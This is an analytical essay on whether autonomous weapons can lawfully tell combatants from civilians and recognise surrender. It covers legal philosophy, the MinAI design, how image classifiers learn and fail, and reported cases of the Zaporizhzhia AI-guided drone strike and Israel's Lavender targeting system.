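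They say little to defend the first premise, because they think it fairly obvious that programs consist of step-by-step instructions. For the second premise, they draw on other philosophers. John McDowell argued in 1979 that anyone who mechanically applied a moral code, however subtle, would sometimes reach conclusions that seem wrong. Jonathan Dancy holds that people judge each situation by its particulars, without applying any general principles. Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, argued that no list of instructions could reproduce the tacit knowledge people use to make decisions.

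Distinction is a legal rule, and a weapon could perhaps apply it correctly without any moral judgement. The argument therefore needs a narrower form:

1. In hard cases, whether the law allows an attack on a person depends on the context and on what that person intends.
2. No finite list of conditions that a sensor can read captures context and intention.
3. A rule-based weapon can apply only such a list.
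4. So a rule-based weapon will misjudge hard cases.

Marcello Guarini and Paul Bello argued in a 2012 book chapter that robots moved from battlefields without civilians to places where civilians live have to work out what people believe, feel and want. Someone running towards a checkpoint may be attacking it or chasing a child. An observer may tell the two apart by a shout, the time of day, or the fact that a school has just closed. It is hard to predict which of these facts will matter, and so hard to list them in advance.

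### Hart's open texture

Whether law is easier to encode than morality, because lawyers have already written it down, depends on what one thinks law is. MacIntosh (2017) distinguishes conceptions of law as unambiguous rules, uncontroversial in every application, from other conceptions, and considers the prospects for automating law under each. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic reason for doubting that legal rules could ever be this unambiguous.

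Hart's example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a family car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a child's electric toy car, and studying the word "vehicle" more closely will not help. Hart called this feature of rules *open texture* and traced it to two human limitations. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not decided what they want to happen in the cases they did not foresee. They can write further rules about how to interpret the first one, but these also use general words and so have unclear cases too.

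The law on direct participation has developed this way. The treaties did not define the phrase, so the ICRC supplied three tests. Saito and colleagues then found that the test of direct causation seems to give the wrong answer for a civilian who launches an autonomous hacking system and walks away. Someone could add a rule for autonomous hacking systems, but the next unforeseen case would require another change.

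Hart thought that rules settle most cases, but that general rules inevitably have unclear edges. This open texture is as much a problem for soldiers and judges as for machines. But a soldier may notice that a case is strange, and can then consider what the rule is for or ask someone senior. A rule-based program evaluates its conditions as true or false, so it classifies the roller skates as a vehicle or as something else without indicating that the case was unusual.

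### Easy cases, soldiers' orders and holding fire

The argument concerns hard cases, but many cases are easy. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow, a longtime critic of autonomous weapons, considered existing systems easily capable of telling a tank from civilian cars and trucks. Every ship also has its own acoustic profile. For targets like these, a weapon may need only a short list of conditions.

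However, a case is often easy because of the place rather than the rule. Sparrow suggests that a robot might identify enemy troops by looking for human-sized heat signatures within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. This would nearly always be right along a front line between two regular armies, but it would often be wrong in a village where farmers own rifles. An armed farmer would produce the same heat and radar readings as a soldier, so people would have to keep the weapon out of the village.

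Another objection is that soldiers also follow written rules, and nobody thinks they must misjudge hard cases because those rules are finite. But rules of engagement can be short, sometimes fitting on a pocket card, because soldiers already know a great deal. "Do not fire on anyone who is surrendering" is a useful instruction to someone who knows what surrendering looks like. Some of the philosophers whom Purves and colleagues cite similarly hold that a person must already have judgement to use a moral principle.

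This defeats the comparison with soldiers, but it does not prove that what soldiers know cannot be written down. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions is rightly wary here. It calls it plausible that moral judgement is not codifiable, but its author "wouldn't bet my life on it" and notes that claims about what AI can never do tend to be disproved. The blog also points out that a program could infer its own principles from many sample cases, so nobody would have to state them. That is a good objection to a claim about all machines, but it does not refute the claim about rule-based weapons, because a program that learns from samples is not applying a list of rules that people wrote.

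An argument against rule-based weapons can rest on the weaker premise that nobody has produced a list of sensor-readable conditions for direct participation in hostilities. The experts the ICRC gathered could not agree on whether bomb-makers or human shields participate directly, even when the guidance was to be in ordinary language for human readers.

The most practical reply is that a weapon does not need to classify everyone. It could hold fire unless its rules clearly permit an attack, which was already the default in Arkin's governor. In hard cases it would usually fail to attack a lawful target, which breaks no law.

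Sparrow considers several restrictions of this kind and finds that each would make the weapon much less useful. If a weapon may attack only people who are firing at that moment, enemy troops will stop firing whenever it comes near, as they have every right to do, and could keep moving and taking up positions. The weapon could still silence enemy guns by circling overhead, which would be valuable, but it could do little else. If it may attack only other unmanned machines, there is little reason to build it. If it needs human approval before every strike, it becomes useless where the enemy jams communications or events move too fast for people, and these are two of the main reasons militaries want autonomous weapons. Against an armed group without uniforms, almost every encounter would be unclear, so a weapon that held fire in unclear cases could do little more than surveillance.

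Even if a military accepts these drawbacks, holding fire in unclear cases protects people only if the weapon's rules classify those cases as unclear. If a soldier drops his rifle at his feet and raises his hands, his human-sized heat signature is still within half a metre of a firearm. Sparrow's rule about heat and firearms therefore clearly permits an attack that the law forbids. To prevent it, the designers would have to add a condition about surrender, which would require a list of what surrender looks like.

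The reply therefore answers the objection when designers can define permitted targets so narrowly that hardly anyone who fits the definition could be entitled to protection, as with a submerged military submarine. In other cases, the reply still depends on the missing list.

### Recognising surrender

Surrender is a good test of whether such a list is possible because the law on it is short and almost nobody disputes it. Under Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, nobody may attack a person who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", so long as that person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. The protection covers anyone the attacker recognised, or should have recognised, as surrendering. The three tests for direct participation do not apply, and the person is protected even in a uniform that clearly identifies their army.

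How soldiers surrender varies by country and type of unit. Sparrow describes the main conventions and judges how well a machine might handle them.

| Who is surrendering | Usual signal | Prospects for a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Tank crew | Turn the turret backwards, open the hatches, stand on or beside the tank | Plausible |
| Submarine crew | Use an underwater telephone, or surface with a white flag and go on deck or into boats | Possible |
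| Surface ship | Flags and lights | Machines already read these reasonably well |
| Aircraft in flight | No widely agreed signal | The question hardly arises |
| Infantry and irregular fighters | Varies; often dropping weapons, leaving cover and raising hands | Extremely difficult in towns and jungle |

Even the white flag, the best-known signal, has more than one meaning. Under the Hague Regulations of 1907, it identifies an envoy who has come to talk to the other side. Some states' military manuals keep to that meaning, while others also teach soldiers to treat the flag as a sign of surrender. Holding fire is the safe response in either case, but people who raised the flag to talk become targets again if the talks fail, whereas people who raised it to surrender do not.

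Movements are ambiguous too. A soldier laying down a rifle has to grip and swing it first, which can briefly look like the start of raising it to the shoulder. Arkin's point about patience applies here, because a robot that does not need to protect itself can wait for the rest of the movement, although a munition already diving at its target has much less time.

Sparrow gave two reasons why machines would have difficulty recognizing surrender. In 2015 he wrote that even the most sophisticated computer vision systems could not reliably recognize objects from a moving platform in natural light. Machine vision has improved greatly since then, so this reason is now weaker. His other reason concerns what surrender is, and better machine vision does not resolve it.

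On his account, a person who surrenders intends to stop fighting and submit to the enemy's control, intends the enemy to see this, and intends to make it so plain that an enemy who missed it would be negligent. A person therefore surrenders by signalling, much as people promise by saying "I promise", and the signal works if the other side can reasonably be expected to understand it. A soldier with nothing white to wave may hold up a map or take off his helmet and kneel. Designers can list the common signals, but the list can never be complete, because the law protects anyone who makes the intention clear by whatever means are at hand. The rule is open-textured in this way even though soldiers mostly find it easy to follow.

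Feigned surrender makes the problem harder. Pretending to surrender in order to attack is a form of *perfidy*, the illegal abuse of protections under the law of war, and an attacker who has good reason to think a surrender is false may ignore it. If a weapon always held fire when it recognised the signal, fighters could raise their hands when it arrived and pick up their rifles when it left. A weapon designed to disregard signals from any unit that had cheated once might kill members of that unit who later surrendered in earnest. To avoid both errors, the weapon would have to tell whether fighters really intended to surrender, which Sparrow considers much harder than recognising the signal.

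Sparrow thinks that people who surrender to a robot that cannot take prisoners may rejoin the war after a reasonable time if no soldiers come to collect them. An army that knows this might come to suspect that every surrender to a robot is a trick, which he says would be disastrous.

Sparrow offers three possible standards for how well a weapon would need to perform: what soldiers actually achieve in combat, what they would achieve if they made every reasonable effort, and near-perfect recognition. He does not choose between them, though he notes that people who justify the laws of war by their results should accept the lowest. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* adds that reliability in telling combatants from people hors de combat varies with the context and with who is using the weapon, so it cannot be reduced to one simple measure. For example, a weapon's success at recognising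 tank crews standing on their hatches is not evidence that it can recognise infantry who are hors de combat in a ruined street.

### Beacons and leashes

If people cannot write a rule that recognises surrender as it is now signalled, they could adopt a signal that machines can recognise. Sparrow considers electronic beacons that would broadcast an internationally agreed signal on an agreed frequency, which a weapon could easily detect. Armies could plausibly fit beacons to ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles. It is harder to imagine every infantry soldier carrying one, and Sparrow finds it "wildly implausible" that militias and insurgents would.

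Beacons would also solve the problem only if they replaced all other signals for surrendering to a machine, since otherwise the weapon would still have to recognise raised hands. But then soldiers who had lost their beacons, or whose batteries were flat, would have no way to surrender to it. Sparrow leaves open whether this would be acceptable. The law forbids orders that there shall be no survivors, and it seems wrong to send a weapon that will attack people who are obviously giving up. On the other hand, no army can guarantee that every attempt to surrender succeeds, since people have always missed signals in battle.

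Another option is to leave the judgement to whoever launches the weapon, which Sparrow calls keeping it on a *tight leash*. A torpedo, for example, needs no rule about surrender because a person has already checked the target. Fired at maximum range, it may take forty minutes to arrive, and the crew of the target ship could surrender in that time. In Sparrow's view their deaths would be a tragedy but not a war crime, provided that the ship was a lawful target at launch and had shown no sign of surrendering.

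A weapon on a *long leash* searches for targets on its own. Sparrow's example is an unmanned submarine ordered to attack all military shipping in a wide area. No human has checked whether the ship it finds has surrendered, and the weapon cannot reliably check either. The longer it searches and the more targets fit its criteria, the more likely it is to find one that has surrendered. Sparrow is conflicted about such weapons. He thinks a commander may perhaps accept responsibility for the risk if the chance of hitting a surrendered crew is low enough, but he still has the intuition that it is wrong to launch something that may strike months later whether or not its target has surrendered.

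The comparison with mines does not settle the matter for him. Treaties ban anti-personnel mines and restrict free-floating naval ones, but the law still allows some modern anti-tank and naval mines. These cannot recognise surrender, though they are good at telling military targets from civilian ones. The law has evidently tolerated some weapons with no rule for surrender, mostly where surrender is rare. That is weak support for using a long-leash weapon against infantry, who surrender far more often than warships do.

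### When the weapon's own strength matters

A person can also be hors de combat without surrendering. Article 41 protects people incapacitated by wounds or sickness, and anyone "in the power of an adverse Party". *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status* (Umbrello and Wood, 2021) argues that this last category is wider than most people think and depends on the attacker's capabilities as well as the target's condition.

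Umbrello and Wood begin with an imaginary encounter in the 1991 Gulf War. A brigade of Coalition tanks, far from any civilians or other friendly troops, comes across an Iraqi platoon on foot. The Iraqis are healthy, carry rifles and have not offered to surrender. As far as the tank crews can tell, they have no radio. But their rifles cannot damage the tanks, and Umbrello and Wood conclude that they are out of the fight. If Coalition foot soldiers are walking beside the tanks, the same platoon becomes a lawful target, because its rifles can kill those soldiers.

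Their drone example works in the same way. An autonomous Reaper is on its way to attack an insurgent leader when it passes over a company of enemy fighters in the hills who cannot harm it. If it is flying alone, it should arguably not attack them. If it is protecting a team of American special forces on the ground, it may attack. A list of the fighters' features would be identical in both cases.

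Umbrello and Wood infer that programmers cannot install a single standard of hors de combat status, even for one type of weapon. Commanders would have to be able to change the standard as circumstances change. They say that during the assault on a city such as Mosul, it makes sense to treat all enemy fighters as in combat unless they are surrendering or badly hurt, because these fighters can still harm the residents. Once the attackers hold the city, many more people are in their power.

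This reading of Article 41 goes well beyond ordinary military practice. Riflemen who cannot hurt a tank may later fight infantry, and armies have long assumed that enemy soldiers may be attacked between battles. Umbrello and Wood consider a train carrying tanks and their crews towards a distant front. The crews may be defenceless and are not yet fighting, but the law lets the enemy attack them. Umbrello and Wood write that there is "no direct response" to this objection, and observe only that the law is already uneven, since it protects a soldier knocked unconscious in battle but not one asleep in barracks. They also accept that reasonable people may disagree about the platoon in the desert.

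Even if they are right, their standard is easy to write down: do not attack people who have no power to harm your side or anyone else. The difficulty is that the weapon would have to establish whether friendly infantry are over the next ridge, whether the platoon has hidden a radio, or, in another of their examples, whether the bridges that a trainload of tanks needs to reach the front will stay out of use. The case therefore supports the premise that a list of *sensor-readable* conditions falls short, but it is a much weaker argument against rules in general. It also shows that commanders would supply facts that the sensors cannot, for as long as they could stay in contact with the weapon.

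### Encoding only the refusals

Jai Galliott and Jason Scholz (2018) respond to the difficulty by proposing rules that cover far less. In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, they call Arkin's governor the most advanced attempt at "maximally-just" AI, which has to reason about everything that is ethically permissible, including proportionality. They think the complexity of such a system creates new chances of fatal error. Their alternative, "minimally-just" AI, or MinAI, contains only a short, fixed list of things that a weapon must not strike.

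In the MinAI design, people choose the target through normal military procedures and send the data to the weapon. As it approaches, the weapon checks for protected symbols such as the red cross, protected places whose locations planners have stored in it (such as hospitals, schools and religious sites), and signs of surrender, including beacons. If it detects an unexpected one, it overrides the order and follows a failsafe instruction. It never selects a target itself, so a missile with MinAI and a human-chosen target is not an autonomous weapon in the usual sense.

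The pair hope AI could prevent incidents such as a missile strike on a Red Cross facility and a guided bomb hitting a railway bridge just as a passenger train arrives. The design suits the first case well, because planners working from an old map might order the strike in good faith, and a weapon that recognised the emblem on the roof could save everyone inside. The train is more difficult because it carries no protected sign and is not a fixed place, so it would need its own rule.

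The argument from codifiability largely does not apply to MinAI, because MinAI only has to recognise clear cases of protection, such as a hospital with a red cross on its roof. Its false positives are also less harmful. If the software detects a red cross where there is none, the military usually loses a chance to strike, whereas a similar mistake by a program that identifies combatants could kill a civilian. Even a mediocre recogniser might therefore be worth installing, as long as the failsafe can divert a falling bomb to a harmless place.

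MinAI's most serious limitation is that it protects only people whom the law has marked, and they are a small minority of those the law protects. A farmer in a field has no emblem, and neither does a family sheltering in a cellar or the civilian driver of an ammunition truck. A stored list of places would miss a clinic that opened in a garage last week.

The weapon can also miss a sign that is there. Smoke, dust or rubble may cover it, the roof may be out of view of a missile that comes in low, and paint that is obvious in daylight may not show up on a heat sensor. Galliott and Scholz concentrate on deliberate interference. In one experiment, researchers put markings that looked like ordinary wear on stop signs, and an image classifier classified every one as a 45-mile-per-hour speed sign. Another team then tested a detector, which has to find the sign in the whole scene first, and it identified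 all of them correctly. Galliott and Scholz suspect that the earlier result depended on perfect manual cropping of the images, and they want MinAI code and data to be open so that people everywhere can keep testing it. The detector's results are more reassuring about deliberate markings than about signs obscured by dirt.

They are less convincing on attacks against the weapon's sensors. They argue that a target that damages or degrades the sensor in self-defence is not behaving like a humanitarian object, so the protective function was not needed. But the people who interfere with a sensor may not be the people who lose its protection. A jammer on a hillside could hide the emblem of the clinic below it, and soldiers with their hands up may be standing beside a gun crew that is still shooting.

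Fighters could also abuse a weapon's refusal to strike protected objects, for example by painting a red cross on an arms depot. Galliott and Scholz reply that this would be perfidy, that militaries could check suspicious sites with the Red Cross, and that the weapon refuses only when the protected object is *unexpected*. If planners already know that the emblem is false, they can account for it and the strike goes ahead.

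That last reply deals with the painted depot, but a weapon that ignores protected objects its planners knew about can correct only for their ignorance, not for their errors of judgement. Suppose planners know about a hospital and wrongly believe that the enemy has turned it into a headquarters. The weapon will then ignore the red cross on the roof and attack. The reply also fails for feigned surrender, because planners cannot know in advance which soldiers will surrender sincerely.

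These gaps matter less when a person has chosen the target, because MinAI then adds a check to whatever care that person took. They would matter much more if a military used the same list in a weapon that selects its own targets. The weapon could then attack anyone who matched the target profile unless they displayed a listed sign, stood in a listed place or surrendered in a listed way. But under the presumption of civilian status, an attacker needs evidence that a person is a lawful target, and the absence of a red cross does not provide it.

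## Learned classifiers: what a system trained on examples actually recognises

Nobody has produced a list of sensor-readable conditions that separates combatants from civilians, but engineers can instead train a classifier on examples. People label each picture or record, and a training procedure fits a program that reproduces the labels as closely as possible. This avoids the argument from codifiability, since nobody has to state a rule. However, a person deciding whether to label an example "combatant" still has to make the legal judgement that the rule-writers could not put into words.

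### From labelled examples to a decision

Inkstick's *AI Is Reshaping Military Decisions on the Battlefield* describes a small project of this kind. The developers gathered 7,747 images of tanks, self-propelled artillery, transport aeroplanes and two types of helicopter. They trained their programs on 6,197 of the images and kept the other 1,550 for testing. They shrank every image to 128 by 128 pixels, so each colour image consisted of 49,152 numbers.

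A classifier combines such numbers, using adjustable *weights*, into a raw score *z* for each label in its set. A standard formula called softmax then converts the raw scores into shares that add up to one:

*p*(label) = e^*z*(label) ÷ (the sum of e^*z* over all the labels)

Suppose a classifier has only three labels and gives a picture raw scores of 3 for tank, 1 for truck and 0 for helicopter. The shares are then about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

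During training, the procedure calculates a penalty, usually −ln *p*, from the share *p* for the label that a person attached to the picture. The penalty is 0.17 if the annotator wrote "tank" and 2.17 if the annotator wrote "truck". In the second case, the procedure changes the weights so that similar pictures will score higher as trucks, whether or not the annotator was right. After many rounds, the weights respond to whatever patterns in the pixels best predict the labels. Deep neural networks have many layers of weights and can pick up complicated patterns. In the project Inkstick describes, a perceptron, which can only add up weighted pixels, got 32.9% of the images right.

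Designers then need a rule for turning scores into decisions. They might accept the label with the highest score, provided it passes a threshold such as 0.8. Arkin's governor uses the same kind of threshold for certainty. With a lower threshold, the system finds more real targets but also produces more false positives.

A weapon's camera rarely shows a single, centred object, so military projects mostly use *detectors*, which find objects as well as label them. Borovyk, Barmak and Lytvynenko describe two common designs in *Detection of military targets from images using deep learning models*. Faster R-CNN reduces the image to a map of visual features, proposes regions that may contain something, and then labels each region and adjusts the box around it. YOLO ("You Only Look Once") lays a grid over the image and finds and labels objects in a single pass, which is quicker.

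Researchers use a few standard measures to report how well a detector works. *Precision* is the share of its detections that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the real objects that it finds. *Mean average precision* combines the two over many thresholds and averages the result over all the labels. These measures all compare the detector's output with labels that people supplied.

### Why "combatant" is a different kind of label from "tank"

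Nearly all the features that define a tank are visible, so two annotators will seldom disagree about a clear photograph of one, and if they do, they can look up the model. A person's legal status, however, depends on enlistment, their role in an armed group or the purpose of an act, none of which a camera records.

A classifier estimates the probability that an annotator would label a person "combatant", given the sensor data. The legally relevant probability is that the person is a lawful target. The two match only if the annotators judged status correctly and the sensor data contain enough information to determine it.

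An image may not contain the information needed to classify the person in it. Suppose a training set contains 100 scenes of a civilian carrying stolen rifles out of a military base, all looking alike, and that in 60 of them the thief was working for the enemy. Even if the annotators knew the truth in every case, the best possible classifier would give each scene a score of 0.6. More pictures, a sharper camera or a larger network would not change that score, because the pictures do not show whom the thief was working for.

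Training fits a classifier's weights to *proxies*, measurable features that tend to occur with the label. In video, these may be clothing, a carried object or a way of moving. In telephone records, they may be contacts and habits. A uniform is a very good proxy on a front line between two regular armies, but it does not help identify fighters who wear none.

The label "soldier" in training data may not match a person's legal status. *Tracking the Unseen* (2026), for example, develops software for following a soldier who passes behind an obstacle and reappears. Its training clips are partly synthetic and partly taken from public web sources and films, with performers instead of military personnel. Practically everyone in the filmed clips is legally a civilian. This is harmless in tracking research, where the software only has to follow the same person from one frame to the next. But a program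 that learns "soldier" from actors learns to recognise costume and equipment.

Annotators also pass on their own standards to the classifier. According to Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset*, the Russian defence ministry has set up a service that gives developers data on the combat use of drones for training AI. Such footage is much closer to real conditions than a film is. But if developers label whatever the pilots attacked as a target, the classifier will learn the pilots' choices, including any unlawful ones, and will get good test scores for repeating them.

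Tools that explain a classifier's output help with only part of this. *Towards Trustworthy Defense AI* (Al-Omari et al., 2026) adds visual explanations that an operator can request to check the results of a military equipment detector. An explanation like this might show that a "combatant" label rests almost entirely on a long thin object in someone's hands, but the operator would still have to know whether carrying a rifle in that district indicates that someone is a combatant.

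The legal scholar Joshua Hughes concludes that deep learning could comply with the rules on targeting only in very narrow circumstances. He thinks fully autonomous weapons should not use it to recognise targets unless developers can make it explainable and able to understand context. Claims about what neural networks cannot understand tend to become outdated, and Hughes made his before today's language models existed. The argument from the fence is narrower and doesn't depend on how capable the network is. Answering it requires giving the system more information than a picture contains. Israel's Lavender system was reportedly designed to use such information.

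### Wrong labels, failed proxies and missing categories

When a classifier marks a protected person as a target, the cause may be a wrong label in the training data, a proxy that no longer matches legal status, or a category that the designers never included. Each cause has a different remedy.

A *wrong label* is an error introduced before training begins. If an annotator watching drone footage marks every farmer carrying a rifle as a combatant, the classifier will reproduce the mistake. If the same annotator labelled the test images, those mistakes will be scored as correct, and the reported accuracy may be excellent. Finding the error requires checking the labels against independent evidence of who those people were. An enemy may also corrupt training data on purpose, a kind of attack that *AutoDetect* (2025) tries to detect in military image collections.

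A *failed proxy* can occur even when every training label is correct. A classifier trained on correctly labelled soldiers in uniform may still mark a soldier as a target after he has been knocked unconscious, and relabelling the old pictures would not fix this. The designers would have to find evidence that a soldier has been incapacitated, such as signs of injury, or the users would have to keep the weapon away from places where the proxy fails.

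A classifier cannot correctly label an object whose category it lacks. *On the influence of artificially distorted images in firearm detection performance* describes recognition as assigning objects to categories "from a given set of classes". In *A Framework for Planning and Execution of Drone Swarm Missions*, a YOLO network trained on a public image collection labelled pictures of tanks as boats or trucks, because the collection contained no tanks.

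The softmax formula has the same weakness. Its shares always add up to one, so the three-label classifier, given a picture of a boat, still has to divide the total among tank, truck and helicopter, and one of these may get a high score by accident. Detectors can also treat an object as background. Neither result shows that the object is unfamiliar. Similarly, a classifier with only the labels "soldier" and "civilian" could not indicate that a soldier is surrendering. The obvious remedy is to add a category, but someone then has to find examples of it and decide what counts as one.

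### Published research on soldiers, civilians and surrender

Few published studies test whether an image classifier can tell combatants from civilians, and even fewer address surrender. Militaries may have secret results. Published studies mostly cover vehicles, and those that include people often put everyone in one category.

Borovyk and colleagues presented a detector at a Ukrainian workshop in April 2025 that first separates "person" from "military equipment", then sorts the equipment into tanks, infantry fighting vehicles and other types. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tests how well publicly available models and data serve a military task. The closest attempt at distinguishing combatants from civilians is a collection of labelled drone images that Shatnawi published in June 2026 in *A Multi-Class UAV Military Object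 Detection Dataset*.

| Work | Labels for people | Where the pictures came from |
|---|---|---|
| Borovyk and colleagues | Person | A public collection of military images, which the team regrouped for each stage |
| *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* | Person | A new military test set, with some objects small or partly hidden |
| Shatnawi | Soldier; people | Soldiers from a video game, civilians from a public image collection |

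The first stage of Borovyk and colleagues' detector reached 91% precision and 90% recall on images not used in training. Their summary gives figures above 91% for every stage, but their results for the second stage, which sorts the equipment, are about 89%. None of these figures measures the distinction between combatants and civilians, because "person" is a correct label for a soldier, a nurse or a child. The vehicle categories have the same problem. If the first stage detects a civilian lorry as equipment, the last stage can label it "truck", a subdivision of military equipment. The *Comparative Study* merges civilian and military vehicles into one class, which is sensible for testing whether civilian training data is useful to a military but removes the legal distinction from the test.

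Shatnawi's collection has separate labels for soldiers and civilians. It contains 7,985 images, including 982 of soldiers and 2,644 of "people", and a YOLO model trained on it reached a mean average precision of 89.6%. That average also covers tanks and drones, so it does not show how often the model mistook a civilian for a soldier.

The choice of images makes the result even harder to apply to a war. Few publicly available images show soldiers as seen from military drones, so the soldiers come from Grand Theft Auto V, a video game in which the researchers could control the scene and the lighting. The civilians come from an existing collection of pedestrian images. A model could therefore get many answers right by telling game graphics from other pictures, although nobody has shown that this one does. The instructions for rebuilding the dataset also call for civilians who look clearly different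 from the soldiers. This gives the model clearer examples to learn from, but it leaves out people such as a farmer in an old army jacket or a fighter in jeans, for whom a weapon would most need a reliable answer.

Simulated pictures can be useful, within limits. In *ST1.0*, Wu, Lian and colleagues trained tank detectors on them and found that average precision fell as the test images more closely resembled real combat. The best average precision was 54.5% on one test set and 42.3% on another. These figures are not directly comparable with Shatnawi's, but tanks are a much easier category than soldiers, and every example was correctly labelled.

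Research on recognising surrender has mainly produced components and proposals. *Robotic Nonprehensile Object Transportation with a Hanging Tray* (2026) is unrelated to war, but it shows how a label for raised hands can be made. The researchers wanted a robot carrying a tray to steer towards a person with a hand up. They used a public collection of images in which people had already marked the positions of noses, eyes, ears and wrists. A short program averaged the height of the visible points on each head and labelled the person "hand-up" if either wrist was above that average, and "hand-down" otherwise. The team then retrained a YOLO model on these two labels and reports that it works robustly.

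That label suits the robot's purpose but would serve a weapon poorly, because someone about to throw a grenade has a wrist above the head and a prisoner with hands clasped behind the neck may not. Training on examples also does not always avoid written rules, since a one-line rule produced all the labels here.

Liu and Szirányi (2021) built a system that lets a drone recognise gestures from people who need rescue. It reduces each person to 18 body joints and classifies the resulting posture. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026) uses their study as its example of flawed methodology, so the study's results are weak evidence that gesture recognition is solved, even for people who want the drone to understand them.

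*A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) comes closer to the legal problem. It proposes that autonomous weapons use ordinary or infrared cameras to recognise wounded, surrendering or unarmed people from their condition and situation, and acknowledges that the weapons must distinguish a wounded soldier on the ground from one lying in ambush. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) is more hopeful. It shows a standard detector finding the red crosses on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital, and describes the wider set of tasks, including recognising basic signs of surrender, as ranging from easy to "difficult, but not impossible". The red cross is at the easy end because its design is fixed. DCAF, a Geneva centre that works on the governance of armed forces and police, confirms that the law gives annotators no similarly fixed list of signals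 for labelling surrender.

### The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian fixed-wing Molniya drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The New York Times reported on 24 August that an experimental AI system had guided it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians.

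According to Ukrainian investigators' reconstruction of the attack, people programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, and its onboard software was to choose the exact point to hit once it arrived. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the evidence, which includes physical finds and conclusions drawn from them.

| What investigators reported finding | What they inferred | What this leaves open |
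|---|---|---|
| No antenna for an operator's signals, and no radio transmissions from the group of about six drones | Nobody was steering | A drone on a fixed, pre-programmed course would not need an operator's signals either |
| A camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputer | The computer made the targeting decision | The module can also do other jobs, such as navigation |
| Unencrypted images of the terrain | The drone could compare them with its surroundings to stay on course | Little |
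| Code indicating which kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack | The drone would choose its own target at the petrol station, probably propane tanks | Whether the software had detected a tank before the crash |

The most important find is code that specifies objects to attack, because it is much more direct evidence of target recognition than the weapon's computer is. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russian autonomous weapons, says that cheaper computers are enough for visual navigation and for following a target that an operator has picked. A Jetson Orin computer can also detect and classify possible targets, so finding one in a weapon suggests target recognition but doesn't prove it.

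Sources differ on which drones the evidence came from. Meduza reports that experts read the module from the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, but Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) attributes the data to drones that had failed to explode. Tom's Hardware mentions modules from both the attack and intact test drones. Reporters photographed the modules in two other drones, and the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in the New York Times article. Headlines also overstate how certain it is that the propane tanks were the target. ZN.ua's *Повністю автономний дрон-вбивця випробувано в Україні* calls them the probable target, and Meduza gives them only as an example. Russia was probably testing drones that choose their own aim point, and the one that struck Zaporizhzhia was plausibly among them.

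The deaths do not appear to have resulted from a recognition error. The drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. Whether or not its software had correctly identified a propane tank, a perfect classifier would not have saved those three people, though better obstacle avoidance might have. The strike is therefore strong evidence that an autonomous weapon can kill civilians through an ordinary flying accident, but very weak evidence about how well machines tell targets apart.

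Had the flight succeeded, the software could have identified a propane tank correctly and the attack could still have been unlawful. A classifier can recognise a propane tank by sight about as well as a military tank, but a propane tank at a petrol station is normally a civilian object. It becomes a military objective only if, for example, the enemy's forces are using the fuel. Whoever programmed the drone to fly to that station had already judged whether the target was lawful, or had failed to. Nothing that investigators described finding would have made the drone call off the attack if people had been standing beside the tanks.

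### Lavender

Lavender, a decision support system of the Israeli army, classified people using records about them instead of pictures. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described it in April 2024 in *"Lavender"*, an article for +972 Magazine and Local Call based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Early in the war that began in October 2023, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

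The army had trained the system on information about known members, then searched the rest of the population for people with similar characteristics. Abraham does not list all the characteristics, but he quotes a book by a commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, that gives examples for this type of machine. They include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. These are all proxies for membership. A militant may change phones to avoid surveillance, but people in a war also lose phones or hand them to relatives, and displaced families move often.

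Abraham's sources described errors that fit this pattern. The system sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. The errors involving civil defence workers may also reflect wrong labels in the training data. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included employees of the Hamas-run internal security ministry in that data. Those employees' communications then helped define what the system recognised as a militant. When the army lowered the threshold, the system marked more people, including more civil defence workers and police officers.

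The figure of about 10% comes from a check by intelligence staff on a sample of several hundred marked people. According to the sources, the system had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases, and the army then authorised its general use. The remaining 10% had only a loose connection to militant groups or none. The implications of such a rate for a whole population depend on the base rate.

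The check measured affiliation, which does not always make someone a lawful target. The ICRC counts many of an armed group's recruiters and financiers as civilians. If the staff who checked the sample counted such people as correct results, the share of people whom the law protected was higher than 10%. It could be lower only if some of the people they rejected were lawful targets for another reason. Nobody outside the army can settle this without knowing which definition the staff used and how they verified it.

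Lavender did not fire weapons itself, so a person could in principle have caught its mistakes. The sources said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, because they knew the armed groups had no women in those roles. This check would catch the error if a target's phone had passed to his wife, but not if it had passed to his brother. In a 2025 study cited by Molfar and AIN, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute warns that people tend to trust automated recommendations too much, and that the risk grows when software supplies more recommendations in less time. If the sources' account is accurate, human review added very little to the classifier's decision.

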